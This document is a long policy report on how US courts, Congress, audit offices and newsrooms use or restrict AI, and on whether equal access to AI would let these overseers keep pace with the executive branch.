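Furman's committee sees no urgent need for the deepfake rule. In a survey published in March 2026, only 15 of 931 federal judges had handled a case in which someone challenged evidence as a deepfake. N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA* reported Furman's comment at the Boston meeting that commentators keep predicting such cases but courts have not yet seen many. Shira Anderson, a policy adviser at OpenAI, told the committee she doubted there would be a scientific way to detect AI-generated images in the future.

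The survey counts challenges, so it misses fakes that nobody suspected. A California judge dismissed a case in September 2025 after plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted a crude, easily spotted deepfake video. In Florida, a woman spent two days in jail after her former boyfriend allegedly used AI to fabricate text messages from her. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. EIN Presswire's *National Center for State Courts raises alarm over AI-generated evidence* describes both cases and quotes Erica Yew, a California judge who thinks fake evidence is much more common than public reports suggest.

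Overley (2026) reported that by November 2026 officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about burdens on lawyers and about how to define AI. A separate committee was considering whether to require lawyers to certify their use of AI in filings. Its staff papers recommended against the requirement because judges can already punish careless filings.

Waiting to adopt AI-specific rules has some advantages. A definition of AI written in 2023 might have fit the systems of 2026 poorly, and bad rules are slow to repeal. In the meantime, judges can exclude unreliable evidence under existing rules, though they may reach different decisions about the same software.

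To compensate for its slowness, the committee intends to finish the deepfake rule now and keep it in reserve, so that it would be "ready to go without delay". But the finished draft would still need public comment and approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress would then have several months to review it. On the usual timetable, a rule published for comment in August 2027 could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest, six years after the committee took up the subject.

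## How have legislatures adopted or restricted AI?

Legislatures restrict AI less than courts do. Both chambers of the US Congress let staff use chatbots for official work, including early drafts of bills and amendments. This saves staff time, but it can make more work for the small group of lawyers who have to get the wording right.

### Bills that arrive half-written

The House Office of Legislative Counsel, which had 78 attorneys in 2025, drafts bills for both parties. Politico reported in 2026 that congressional staff and outside groups had begun sending it text from ChatGPT and Claude. A person who has advised the office on technology said its lawyers spend more time fixing such text than they would spend writing the bill from scratch, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*.

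Wade Ballou, who used to run the office, said AI struggles to tell whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. A chatbot may also cite the wrong statute, or define "state" as only the 50 states, which could exclude Washington, D.C., and tribal nations from a federal programme. When a member sends twenty finished pages instead of just an idea, the lawyer has to notice that nobody has chosen a kind of tax break before asking the member which one she wants.

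The claim about repair time comes from one anonymous adviser, and no published figures compare the hours. Warren Burke, who heads the office, declined to comment to Politico, but he told Congress in March 2026 that outside text, whether written by a person or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise. So AI seems to be adding to an older problem. Politico also reported that no bill put to a vote in either chamber had turned out to be written entirely by AI.

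### What the 72 percent figure measures

News reports often illustrate the problem with a 72 percent rise in requests to the office. The figure covers only the first 60 days of each two-year Congress (Burke 2025, *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*), but Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’* describes it as the increase between 2023 and 2025. Burke's March 2026 testimony covers 13 months, and subtracting the 60-day figures from the 13-month figures gives the middle row below.

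| Period | Requests from January 2023 | Requests from January 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| Rest of the first 13 months | 18,708 | 17,616 | −6% |
| First 13 months together | 21,979 | 23,239 | +6% |

After the early rush, members sent fewer requests than they had two years before, perhaps because many of them had started sooner. The House needed 15 ballots to elect a Speaker in January 2023, which delayed everything else, but only one in January 2025.

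Nearly four fifths of the longer-term growth in the number of bills introduced in the House also came before ChatGPT could have had much effect. Members introduced 6,536 bills in 2015 and 2016, 9,709 in 2021 and 2022, and 10,564 in 2023 and 2024.

None of these figures shows how much of the increase AI caused. Burke did not blame AI for the 72 percent increase in 2025, and in 2026 he wrote that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload", which suggests he expected most of the effect to come later. If AI has already made the work harder, the number of requests would not show it, because a request that takes twice as long still counts as one. To measure that effect, the office would have to record how many hours each request takes and whether it arrived with a draft.

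### Can the office use AI itself?

Charlotte Lee, who helped design one of the office's tools, complained to Politico that members and interest groups can write with AI while the office's lawyers can't use commercial AI at all. Her claim about the lawyers appears too strong, because Burke testified in 2026 that some of his staff are evaluating Microsoft Copilot for tasks such as legal research, with the House's permission. This is only a trial, though, so Lee may be right about how most of the lawyers work.

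The office also has the Comparative Print Suite, the tool Lee worked on, which shows how a bill would change existing law. If it can't determine where a change belongs, it returns an error rather than a guess. Burke said in April 2025 that the House already used the tool, although Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* presents it as a response to AI-drafted bills. The tool can show a lawyer that a bill creates a tax credit, but not whether the member wanted one.

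### Moving the delay to the experts

Suppose a staffer spends six hours drafting a bill and a lawyer spends ten hours finishing it. With a chatbot, the staffer needs one hour but the lawyer needs fourteen. The total falls from sixteen hours to fifteen, so the House appears slightly more efficient. But each lawyer can finish 29 percent fewer bills, so members, who are already waiting for the lawyers, wait longer. The staffer has little reason to stop using the chatbot, because her office doesn't pay for the lawyer's time.

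The House can hire more lawyers, but they take years to become experts. Between 2018 and April 2025 the office grew 55 percent, from 47 attorneys to 73. Their average experience fell from 15.5 years to 12.1, so their combined experience grew by only about 21 percent. Burke describes a "training bottleneck", in which the experts who should be teaching recruits are themselves behind on drafting. He eased it in 2025 by rehiring four former attorneys, who needed no training.

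He also introduced a "formatting only" track for clients who already have text and don't want a legal review. This frees lawyers for other bills, but it would also let a chatbot's mistakes through. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator, told McQue she worried that lobbyists could use AI to write amendments and get them to a committee chair without a lawyer reading them, though she knew of no case where this had happened.

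A better remedy may be to settle the policy before anyone writes the text, as Congress used to do. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* describes how members of the House tax committee once debated proposals as concepts. The chief drafter, Ward Hussey, then questioned staff about their choices before he wrote the bill. In the mid-1990s, the committee began to demand legislative language first, and later drafting relied less on a few experts. The blog suggests that staff could use AI to work through questions like Hussey's step by step, but Politico's sources saw staff who draft by chatbot learning less about the issue.

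This has probably not slowed Congress's checks on the executive much so far. Most bills never become law, and the bill to release the Epstein files spent months waiting for House leaders, not for drafters. The annual defence bill is more worrying, because Congress uses it to set rules for the military and has to handle a great many amendments quickly. Members filed more than 1,387 amendments to the 2025 bill, and the House accepted 338. If lawyers can't check such amendments properly, Congress may pass limits on the executive that contain loopholes.

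### What the House and Senate allow

The two chambers now allow nearly the same chatbots. The table combines information from The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*, FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. The last, a republished Washington Post report, describes the situation in August 2026.

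| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini |
| Main decisions | AI policy in September 2024; Copilot open to all offices from January 2026 | Limited use from 2023; all three approved for official Senate data in March 2026 |
| Data that staff must keep out | Sensitive material, including constituents' personal information | Personal information and details of physical security |
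| Other known limits | No deepfakes, personnel decisions or finalising of legislation | Each office may add its own |

In 2023 the Senate let staff use ChatGPT and two competing chatbots, but only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. Its October 2025 framework separates non-sensitive data from official Senate data. The three chatbots approved in March 2026 were the first that staff could use with official Senate data.

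In *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews, 2026), Aubrey Wilson of POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, said the lists differ because each chamber has its own IT office. That doesn't explain why the Senate left out Claude. WDBO, a radio station, pointed out that Claude's developer, Anthropic, was in a dispute with the Trump administration at the time, but nobody has shown that this was the reason. The Senate's list may well grow. In April 2026 the chamber's security staff were assessing about 40 AI tools, according to Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026).

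Neither chamber of Congress publishes its list of approved tools or explains how a tool qualifies. Wilson (2026) says in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* that the House often takes more than a year to approve new technology and that some applicants never get a formal answer. Wilson was asking Congress to fund a faster process, but the delay she describes is the same institutional inertia that holds back federal agencies.

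Congress places only weak limits on AI tools once they are in use. In June 2026 the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed a summary of a defence amendment that still contained the words "Claude responded". This broke no House rule. The Washington Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staff. Most of the staff said they didn't know the rules, and nobody could name anyone either chamber had disciplined for breaking them. Some offices are stricter. Senator Elissa Slotkin requires training and makes unannounced checks, and some House members ban AI altogether.

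### How many people use it

The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and staff were using about half of them by August 2026. Some staff also use other chatbots, so this figure doesn't show how many use AI in total.

In state legislatures, 44 percent of staff used AI at work in 2025, up from 20 percent in 2024, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures survey reported by The Economist (2026). The figure may include people who asked a chatbot a single question as well as those who draft bills with it every day. Use has grown partly because some legislators lack staff. Legislators in South Dakota have no full-time staff, and one senator there, Amber Hulse, told The Washington Post that she uses AI for almost everything, including writing legislation.

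Parliaments in Brazil, Italy and India were turning to AI to transcribe and translate debates and to search legislative records, according to an article from Northeastern University. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies also has a system called Ulysses, whose uses include sorting the public's comments on bills. In December 2024, the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of parliaments, published non-binding guidelines on AI for parliaments.

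In 2015 an Italian opposition senator, Roberto Calderoli, used a simple program to produce more than 80 million amendments in protest at a constitutional reform. The Senate's president refused to accept them. A legislature can reject mass submissions from its own members more easily than a court can turn away tens of thousands of detainees.

### More writing or more checking?

People familiar with the House's operations told The Washington Post that Congress adopted AI quickly partly to keep up with the executive branch. One said that otherwise "we're not performing effective oversight". But most of the uses the newspaper found have little to do with oversight. Staff use AI to write speeches, press releases and amendments, answer letters, find reporters to call and manage advertising budgets. One press secretary, whose office limits AI use, regretted missing out on the opinion articles it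 could otherwise "churn out".

There are some exceptions:

- A House subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and questions to ask them.
- A Senate committee staffer uses ChatGPT to get through agency reports of 40 or 50 pages, according to the Washington Examiner.
- Zachary Florman, who works for a House Democrat, built a bot in his free time that summarises bills coming up for a vote. It also flags procedural moves by the majority that members might otherwise miss.

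Congressional offices probably use AI more for writing speeches and press releases than for reading agency reports, because the tools suit writing better. A press release doesn't require giving the tool thousands of pages or confidential material. Nobody has counted the hours spent on each, though, and journalists may prefer stories about speeches. According to the memo reprinted in 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*, the Senate's Copilot can't search shared folders or email by itself, so investigators with 50,000 pages of agency records would have to give it the pages. They might not be allowed to, since *Generative AI Use Policy*, a template for congressional offices, has staff keep confidential committee material out of AI tools.

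Time saved on letters could still help oversight if staff spent it reading agency records. Sydney Broome, a press secretary, saves three or four hours a week by having Claude look things up, but she probably spends that time on more publicity work, since that is her job.

The Congressional Research Service, which writes nonpartisan reports and bill summaries for members, has tried to use AI to clear a backlog. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June 2026 that it had tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and that fewer than 3 percent of the results met its standards (FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026)). The service judged coherence, relevance and objectivity as well as accuracy, so the results that failed did not necessarily contain false statements. Some of the models must have been old by the end of the tests.

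Wilson thinks the service is asking too much. It has thousands of bills without summaries, and a slightly flawed summary of a minor bill may be more useful than none. The service's caution makes more sense for bills about to come to a vote, since both parties rely on it to be right. Donfried wants $1.6 million a year for specialised models and five technical staff. Her service already uses AI to analyse public comments on regulations, which could help Congress see what an agency has ignored.

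### A bot for one Senate rule

In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, announced $1.6 trillion in proposed spending and tax cuts prepared with help from an AI tool. According to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026), the "Byrd Bot" searches documents and writes text to satisfy the Senate's Byrd Rule. Under that rule, senators can object to any provision of a reconciliation bill that doesn't affect the budget. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass budget bills with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes.

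A tool built for one rule is more likely to succeed than a general chatbot, because its makers can give it the rule and past decisions about it. The rule excludes provisions that change neither spending nor revenue, which the tool can easily spot. But it also excludes provisions whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to some other purpose, and the Senate's parliamentarian has to judge that case by case. When the group announced the bot, the Senate had not yet considered the proposal, so no one could know how often the parliamentarian would agree with the bot.

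The bot was meant to get legislation past a check. A summary of the plan said it would help Republicans "preempt Democrat challenges", according to Bloomberg Government. Democrats could build the same tool to look for violations in Republican text, and their job might be easier, since a single flaw is enough for a challenge.

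## How have audit offices and the press adopted or restricted AI?

Audit offices are the overseers best placed to check government activity on a large scale. Many now use AI, but they have published very little evidence that it speeds up their audits. Journalists could use similar tools to search records, but they often can't get the records.

Auditors can examine government decisions without waiting for a complaint, whereas courts review them only when someone sues. American and British law gives the national audit office a right to see agencies' records. EU treaties give a similar right to the European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's spending and doesn't decide lawsuits. An auditor can therefore ask for every payment a department made last year and look for patterns that no single recipient could see.

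### Checking everything instead of a sample

Auditors usually test a sample because they can't read everything, but a sample is a poor way to find rare abuses. If 50 of a million payments are fraudulent, a random sample of 400 has a 2 percent chance of including any of the 50.

AI can examine every one of a million payments, which Du counts among its main benefits in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing*. Du also describes examples from a congress of INTOSAI, the international association of national audit offices. India's audit office used AI to look for tenders that officials had repeatedly cancelled and for rival bidders who shared an internet address, since both can be signs of collusion.

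Kenya's audit office is testing AI on the financial statements of more than 9,000 public bodies. Its head, Nancy Gathungu, said tasks that used to take between 30 minutes and several days now take three to five seconds. At 30 minutes each, 9,000 statements would take one auditor more than two years, compared with 12.5 hours at five seconds each. Du gives no error rate for the system, so it is unclear how much of this work people have to repeat.

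Auditors can also test the lag argument's first premise, that AI speeds up government action. Twelve audit offices, led by Israel's and including those of France, Italy and Poland, compared how well their governments had prepared for AI (SAI Israel, 2026). According to the National Audit Office of Estonia, the governments' AI tools had not yet made decisions significantly faster. This is better evidence than the agencies' own speed figures, because the auditors weren't promoting a product. But they mainly compared preparedness, and neither the United States nor Britain took part.

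### Tools in four audit offices

In March 2026 GAO, Congress's audit office, listed ten uses of AI, five of them in operation. One tool groups public comments on regulations by theme. Another searches the yearly audits of organisations that spend federal money. The health department re-scores audits of this kind in its AERO initiative. GAO described the generative AI tool for its own staff as a "late-stage prototype". GAO's previous head, Gene Dodaro, had told Congress that the office was developing a language model to search its reports, FedScoop reported.

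Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts (TCU) says its chatbot, ChatTCU, has handled more than 4.3 million messages since 2023. The latest version includes agents that help draft decisions, analyse appeals and check financial reports, and a person must review their work. TCU has shared the code with more than 160 public bodies, including the audit offices of Chile, Honduras and Mongolia. Its rules on generative AI apply to employees, interns and contractors, even when they handle the court's data on personal devices (TCU).

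The number of messages shows that people use ChatTCU, but not that audits finish sooner. Faster audits would matter more in Brazil than in the United States, because TCU, unlike GAO, can order an agency to suspend a tender and can fine officials.

| Office | Generative AI for staff | Reported saving from digital tools |
|---|---|---|
| GAO (United States) | Late-stage prototype in March 2026 | No figure found |
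| National Audit Office (Britain) | Microsoft Copilot, after pilots | Five fewer recruits than planned, from a different tool |
| European Court of Auditors | Half of staff by November 2025, with all planned by early 2026 | No figure found |
| TCU (Brazil) | ChatTCU, since 2023 | No figure found |

These offices are probably ahead of most others. More than 60 audit offices, roughly a third of INTOSAI's members, answered a survey that Du describes. Ninety percent planned to use AI in their audits, and 92 percent thought it could improve the results. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, consulted 15 audit institutions and found that 87 percent had at least one AI tool in regular use. Many of those tools were small or still being tested, according to Digital Watch's *OECD finds audit institutions are building AI capacity but struggling to scale*.

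### Five fewer recruits

The clearest published saving comes from Britain's National Audit Office, which hired five fewer people than planned after it introduced DataSnipper, an off-the-shelf tool that automates routine audit tests (*Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26*, 2026). That is less than half a percent of its roughly 1,100 staff. The tool may have saved more time than this, since auditors could have spent some of the saved time on harder questions.

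The same report contains a better measure of lag, the share of audits of government accounts that the office finished before Parliament's summer break. That share rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 64 percent in 2025, so members of Parliament could examine more audits sooner. The office's head, Gareth Davies, attributed the increase to work with departments' finance teams and did not mention AI.

In *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026), the National Audit Office calls its own adoption of AI "early and uneven" and doesn't expect AI to become routine until 2030–2035. It plans to roll out Copilot before it starts measuring the costs and benefits.

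GAO needs savings more urgently because its staff is shrinking. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, its acting head, Orice Williams Brown (2026), asked Congress to fund 3,210 staff, down from 3,353 in 2026 and 10.2 percent fewer than at the end of fiscal year 2024. Each remaining employee would have to do about 11 percent more work for GAO to produce as much as it did in 2024, so the first gains from AI would only make up for lost staff.

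GAO's chief data officer, Lindsey Saul, says AI is helping the agency keep up with growing demand from Congress, according to Federal News Network's *GAO leans into AI as research tool*. This can't be confirmed yet because GAO still has to develop a process for tracking what its AI costs and saves, according to its *AI Strategy* (2026).

The European Court of Auditors has found that it may need to change its methods before AI helps much. When it tried using AI to fill in audit checklists, it learned that rewriting the questions would make the answers considerably more accurate. In its *Artificial Intelligence strategy 2026-2030*, the Court also warns that some gains may come late because people have to supervise the tools. Its language department, which publishes reports in 24 languages, had mixed results with AI, according to its *2025 Activity report of the authorising officer by delegation*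 (2026).

### From a warning to a finding

Auditors have to be able to defend each finding with evidence, and a warning from an AI system isn't enough. GAO requires a person to review any AI-generated content that informs an audit. The content must also be based on sources that people can verify, and staff must disclose it. GAO also says AI can't replace site visits and other first-hand evidence.

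These rules limit how much time AI can save. In the example of a million payments, suppose an AI system catches 45 of the 50 fraudulent ones and wrongly flags one in every thousand honest ones. Auditors will receive about 1,045 warnings. If each takes half a day to investigate, the work will occupy more than two auditors for a year. That is far less work than reading a million files, but it takes much longer than the few hours the AI might need. GAO then normally gives the agency up to 30 days to comment on a draft report.

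Confidentiality also restricts which AI tools auditors can use, because they can't paste the tax records, medical files and military secrets they handle into a public chatbot. The European Court of Auditors may therefore run some models on its own computers, an option it explored in 2025 in a short project called ECAGPT. It also wants its rules for classifying documents to match those of the bodies it audits, so that a file keeps the same protection when an auditor gives it to an AI tool. In Britain, financial audit is regulated, so any AI used in it has to go through the same quality controls as other audit methods.

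An audit office's legal right to see records can also be hard to enforce. In 2002 GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records about his energy task force. A judge ruled that GAO's head lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, and GAO did not appeal.

GAO also has little freedom to choose its subjects. At least 95 percent of its resources go to work that Congress has requested or required by law, according to Williams Brown. If Congress doesn't ask about a subject, GAO may have few people available to examine it.

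### The dismissal of the inspectors general

Inspectors general work inside the agencies they oversee, so they can often notice a problem before GAO does. They are also easier for a president to remove. On 24 January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither.

Eight of them sued. In September, eight months after the dismissals, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law. She did not reinstate them, because he could have given the required notice and dismissed them again 30 days later. Even an immediate ruling might therefore have protected them for only a month.

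Paul Martin, the inspector general for USAID, lost his job in February, a day after his office warned that the aid freeze and staff cuts had made it harder to monitor $8.2 billion in unspent humanitarian aid. His office had noticed the problem within weeks, so oversight lag doesn't explain why the warning failed to protect the agency or his job.

Congress has still supported some bulk checking by inspectors general. In 2025 it gave nine more years to the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a group of inspectors general whose data centre looks for fraud in federal programmes. These searches mostly catch people and companies that cheat the government, as AERO is meant to do, and presidents have much less reason to resist them than to resist an investigation of their own officials.

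### Newsrooms

News organisations' restrictions on AI mainly concern writing. In August 2023 the Associated Press told its journalists not to use generative AI to create publishable content and to treat anything it produced as unvetted source material. The New York Times gave its newsroom AI tools in February 2025 for tasks such as summarising articles and suggesting headlines. It told staff not to draft or substantially revise articles with AI, and not to enter confidential information from sources into outside tools.

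These rules still allow reporters to search public records with AI, which would help oversight more than faster writing would. Searching leaked documents this way is riskier, because a reporter who uploads them to an outside company's chatbot could expose the person who supplied them. A newsroom can run a model on its own computers instead, but small newspapers may lack the staff to set one up.

Newsrooms have also lost many of the people who would investigate what AI finds. According to the Pew Research Center, American newspapers employed about 71,000 newsroom staff in 2008 and about 31,000 in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. AI can help the remaining reporters read a thousand pages in an afternoon, but they still have to wait for agencies to release public records, often well beyond the legal deadline.

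### Are chatbots adding to the backlog?

AI could lengthen the wait for government records by making requests easier to write. Information requests to American federal agencies rose about 25 percent, from about 1.2 million in the 2023 fiscal year to 1.5 million in 2024. The rise coincided with the spread of chatbots but may have other causes. The Department of Homeland Security receives more than half of all requests, many of them from people who want their own immigration files and have good reasons to ask with or without AI.

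Agencies' annual reports give the number of requests and overdue replies but not how people wrote the requests, so there is no official American figure for the share written with AI. If chatbots were the main cause of the growth in requests, requests should also have grown quickly at agencies that hold few personal files. Chatbots might also have made requests longer, since they can list twenty kinds of document as easily as two, but the totals wouldn't show this.

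### Who can check at scale?

| Overseer | Ability to check in bulk | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Audit offices | High, across the whole government | Verifying findings, refused records and, in many countries, no power to stop an action |
| Inspectors general | High, within one agency | Dismissal by the president |
| News organisations | High only when they have the records | Slow replies, protection of sources and too few staff |
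| Courts | Low, since they wait for cases | Limits on rulings that protect everyone affected |

In the United States, the overseers that can check many cases at once mostly lack the power to stop the problems they find. Courts have that power but usually see only the cases people bring. AI would therefore help oversight more if auditors' findings reached court quickly. For example, an audit showing that an agency had made the same error in a thousand cases could help lawyers persuade a judge to treat the people affected as a class, so that they wouldn't each have to sue separately.

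## Would equal access to AI let overseers keep up?

Equal access to AI would help overseers understand what the executive is doing, but it probably wouldn't be enough for them to keep up. Courts and legislatures also lose time waiting for records, votes, hearings and compliance, and AI does little to shorten those waits.

There is still a strong argument for equal access. In *Rapid fire governance*, Fisher argues that the executive will otherwise gain most from AI because it already employs the most people. He therefore wants a law that guarantees Congress equal access, and wants Congress and the courts to get AI first.

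He also thinks AI could correct a weakness in the system of inspectors general. When Congress set up the system by statute in 1978, Congress had no way to hire and manage inspectors itself, so it left that to the executive branch they were supposed to check. Automated inspectors would need no managers, and Congress and the executive branch could vet them jointly. They might also be harder for a president to dismiss, provided Congress controlled the computers they ran on.

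Fisher's demand for equal computing power is less convincing. Agencies use computers to forecast the weather, pay pensions and read medical scans, and Congress can check that work without matching all of their computing power. An overseer needs enough capacity to review actions slightly faster than they arrive. A committee also needs access to the records, without which more computing power wouldn't help.

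His plan to let Congress quickly cut off payment for the executive's AI also has a legal problem. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't overrule the executive without passing a law, which the president can veto. Congress could get around this by paying for AI one month at a time, so that the money would run out unless it voted for more. But then systems that sick or elderly people depend on could shut down whenever Congress deadlocked.

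### The capability-accountability trap

Caputo makes a more developed case, starting with railways. In 1871 a speeding locomotive hit a stationary train at Revere, near Boston, and killed 29 passengers. An investigation found that the railway had broken no law. Legislatures and judges didn't know enough about railways to write or apply better rules, so governments set up commissions of experts, including the federal Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887.

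The experts could work out whether a freight rate was fair, but judges couldn't tell whether the experts were right, so the courts settled for checking procedure, such as whether the commission had held a hearing and based its decision on written evidence. Caputo calls this the capability-accountability trap. A government needs expertise to deal with new technology, but the more expert it becomes, the harder it is for outsiders to hold it to account. Each attempt to restore control added procedure, until the procedure became hard to follow.

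Caputo thinks AI could loosen the trap by making complex decisions easier to scrutinize without making them simpler. Congressional staff could ask an AI questions about a regulation's record in ordinary language, including which assumptions its conclusion depends on. Suppose a safety rule costs $3 billion a year and saves 300 lives. If the agency values each life at $12 million, the benefits are $3.6 billion, which is more than the rule costs. At $9 million, they are $2.7 billion, which is less. A legislator can have an opinion about which value to use without understanding the engineering, but today that number may be deep in a long document that nobody in her office has read.

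A court could test an agency's reasoning in the same way. A clerk could ask an AI where the agency answered an objection, or whether any study in the record contradicts the agency's main finding, and then read the pages the AI cites. This would make it harder for an agency to hide a weak argument in a long document, though it wouldn't make the judge an expert on air pollution.

Caputo expects AI to help most with routine decisions such as disability claims, where officials apply fairly clear criteria. AI can't settle how much a government should spend to save a life. He also warns that agencies could build chatbots that play down the costs of their own proposals. Overseers would therefore need their own tools, which he suggests GAO and Congress's other support agencies could develop. Those tools would still rely on records written mostly by the agencies they oversee.

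### Which delays AI can shorten

Suppose an overseer without AI needs 100 days to stop an unlawful action. The table divides that time among the four delays that make up oversight lag. The numbers are invented, but they reflect where AI seems most useful.

| Delay | Days without AI | Days with AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 20 | 10 | AI can search every record, if the agency kept records and hands them over |
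| Understanding | 30 | 10 | AI can summarise long files and find the assumptions that matter |
| Deciding | 30 | 30 | Judges still hold hearings, and legislators still need a majority |
| Making the decision effective | 20 | 20 | The agency still has to obey, and may appeal first |
| **Total** | **100** | **70** | |

The lag falls by 30 percent. But suppose AI also cuts the time the agency needs for each action from ten days to five. The agency then completes 14 actions before the overseer stops the first one, up from 10. Even if AI let the overseer notice and understand actions instantly, the lag would still be 50 days, and the agency would complete 10 actions in that time, as many as it did without AI.

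Real overseers could do better than this if AI also saved judges research time, or worse if it gave overseers more work, as it may have in Brazil's courts and the House Office of the Legislative Counsel.

AI also can't give an overseer new authority, or the will to use the authority it has. Caputo accepts that AI cannot make legislators supervise an agency when they think doing so would hurt them politically, or when they would rather blame the agency for an unpopular result.

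### Who gets the newest models?

The executive gets some of the newest models before anyone else outside the companies that make them. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which calls for a voluntary agreement with AI developers under which the federal government can have up to 30 days of exclusive access to the most advanced models before their release. Certain "trusted partners" also get them before the general public. This description of the order comes from the nonprofit Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over these arrangements.

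Epoch AI found that a new model takes the lead about every seven weeks. If the executive received each new leading model 30 days early, it would have a better model than Congress for 30 of every 49 days, or about 61 percent of the time. This is an upper limit, because some developers may offer less time and officials may use the model only for testing. Press reports cited in the Protect Democracy memorandum describe a secure environment that logs all access, which sounds more like testing than everyday work.

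The House's slow approvals probably hold Congress back more than an extra 30 days would, since they often take over a year. Price doesn't seem to be the main obstacle either. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1, days after OpenAI offered ChatGPT to executive agencies on similar terms.

The executive can also take models away from everyone. On 12 June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an order that led it to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. The bureau lifted its controls 18 days later. A company called Legion LegalTech had sued the government only a week before that. Any House office that relied on the two models would have lost them too, so the executive can end equal access that depends on commercial products by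 stopping their sale.

Outsiders can't tell how unequal the access is, because the White House has not published its agreement with the developers. On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis, and on 1 September it sued four executive bodies. It wanted the records by 30 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive is choosing, without any oversight from Congress or the public, which companies can release their products.

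The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One of them was the seven-page agreement itself. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, which it said came despite a deal the two sides had made in September.

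The White House has a case for some secrecy. It argues that tests related to national security may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*. Publishing a test's details could also help a developer pass it dishonestly. But Protect Democracy points out that the executive order classifies only the method for deciding which models to review. In August a White House official suggested the agreement was unclassified, but the government now claims the exemption for classified records and two others.

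Protect Democracy had waited 84 days for this answer. An AI system could read 60 pages in seconds, so better AI would have saved the group almost no time.

### What Congress built in the 1970s

Congress had a similar problem under President Nixon. When he refused to spend billions of dollars it had approved, Congress depended on his budget office for many of the figures it needed to argue with him. In 1974 it passed a law that restricted such refusals and created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which gave Congress its own economists.

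The CBO estimates the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves. It has often contradicted presidents, including those whose party controlled Congress. In 1994, for example, the Clinton administration said its health plan would reduce the deficit by nearly $60 billion over six years, but the CBO estimated that it would increase the deficit by $74 billion. The plan failed that year for many reasons, but the administration could no longer expect its figures to go unchallenged.

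The Office of Technology Assessment did similar work on science. Congress created it in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995, after it had produced about 750 studies, as Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* recounts. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to give many more federal employees lie detector tests, partly to find out who was leaking secrets. The office reviewed the research and found no good evidence that the tests worked for screening staff. Congress delayed part of the plan, and the administration suspended it the next year.

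Republicans closed the office after winning both chambers in the 1994 elections. They had promised to cut Congress's own budget, and the office cost a little over $20 million a year. Its critics said that other bodies could do the same work and that its studies, which often took more than a year, arrived too late to be useful. Some conservatives also resented its criticism of Reagan's plan for missile defence in space. It is hard to say which reason mattered most, but closing the office was an easy way for the party to show it could save money.

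The CBO probably survived because Congress had made it part of the legislative process. The budget rules use its estimates, so closing it would mean changing how Congress passes bills. By contrast, nothing stopped when a technology study was late or missing. Legislators who want AI for oversight could copy the CBO's more durable design, for example by requiring an independent analysis of an agency's AI system before a committee votes to fund it. If they only buy software for staff who want it, the next majority can cancel the contract with little notice from anyone.

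According to Asterisk, Senators Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, have introduced a bill to revive the technology office. Asterisk argues that this is politically plausible because it would strengthen Congress as a whole rather than one party. It also acknowledges that spreading power beyond the executive would make it harder for a future president with good policies to act quickly.

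### Making the executive keep records

Other remedies would place new requirements on the executive. Forethought wants governments to log all their use of AI and treat the logs as federal records, so agencies could not legally delete them at will. That would rule out the Department of Transportation's policy of deleting most prompts and outputs after seven days. AI companies often can't keep the logs instead, because their government contracts forbid them to store any data.

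Storing the logs would be cheap. If two million federal employees each had 20 exchanges with a chatbot every working day, and each exchange took up 10 kilobytes, a year of logs would fill about 100 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large hard drives. AI agents that work all day would produce far more. Securing the logs would cost more than storing them, since they would contain medical files, tax returns and military plans, and foreign spies would want them.

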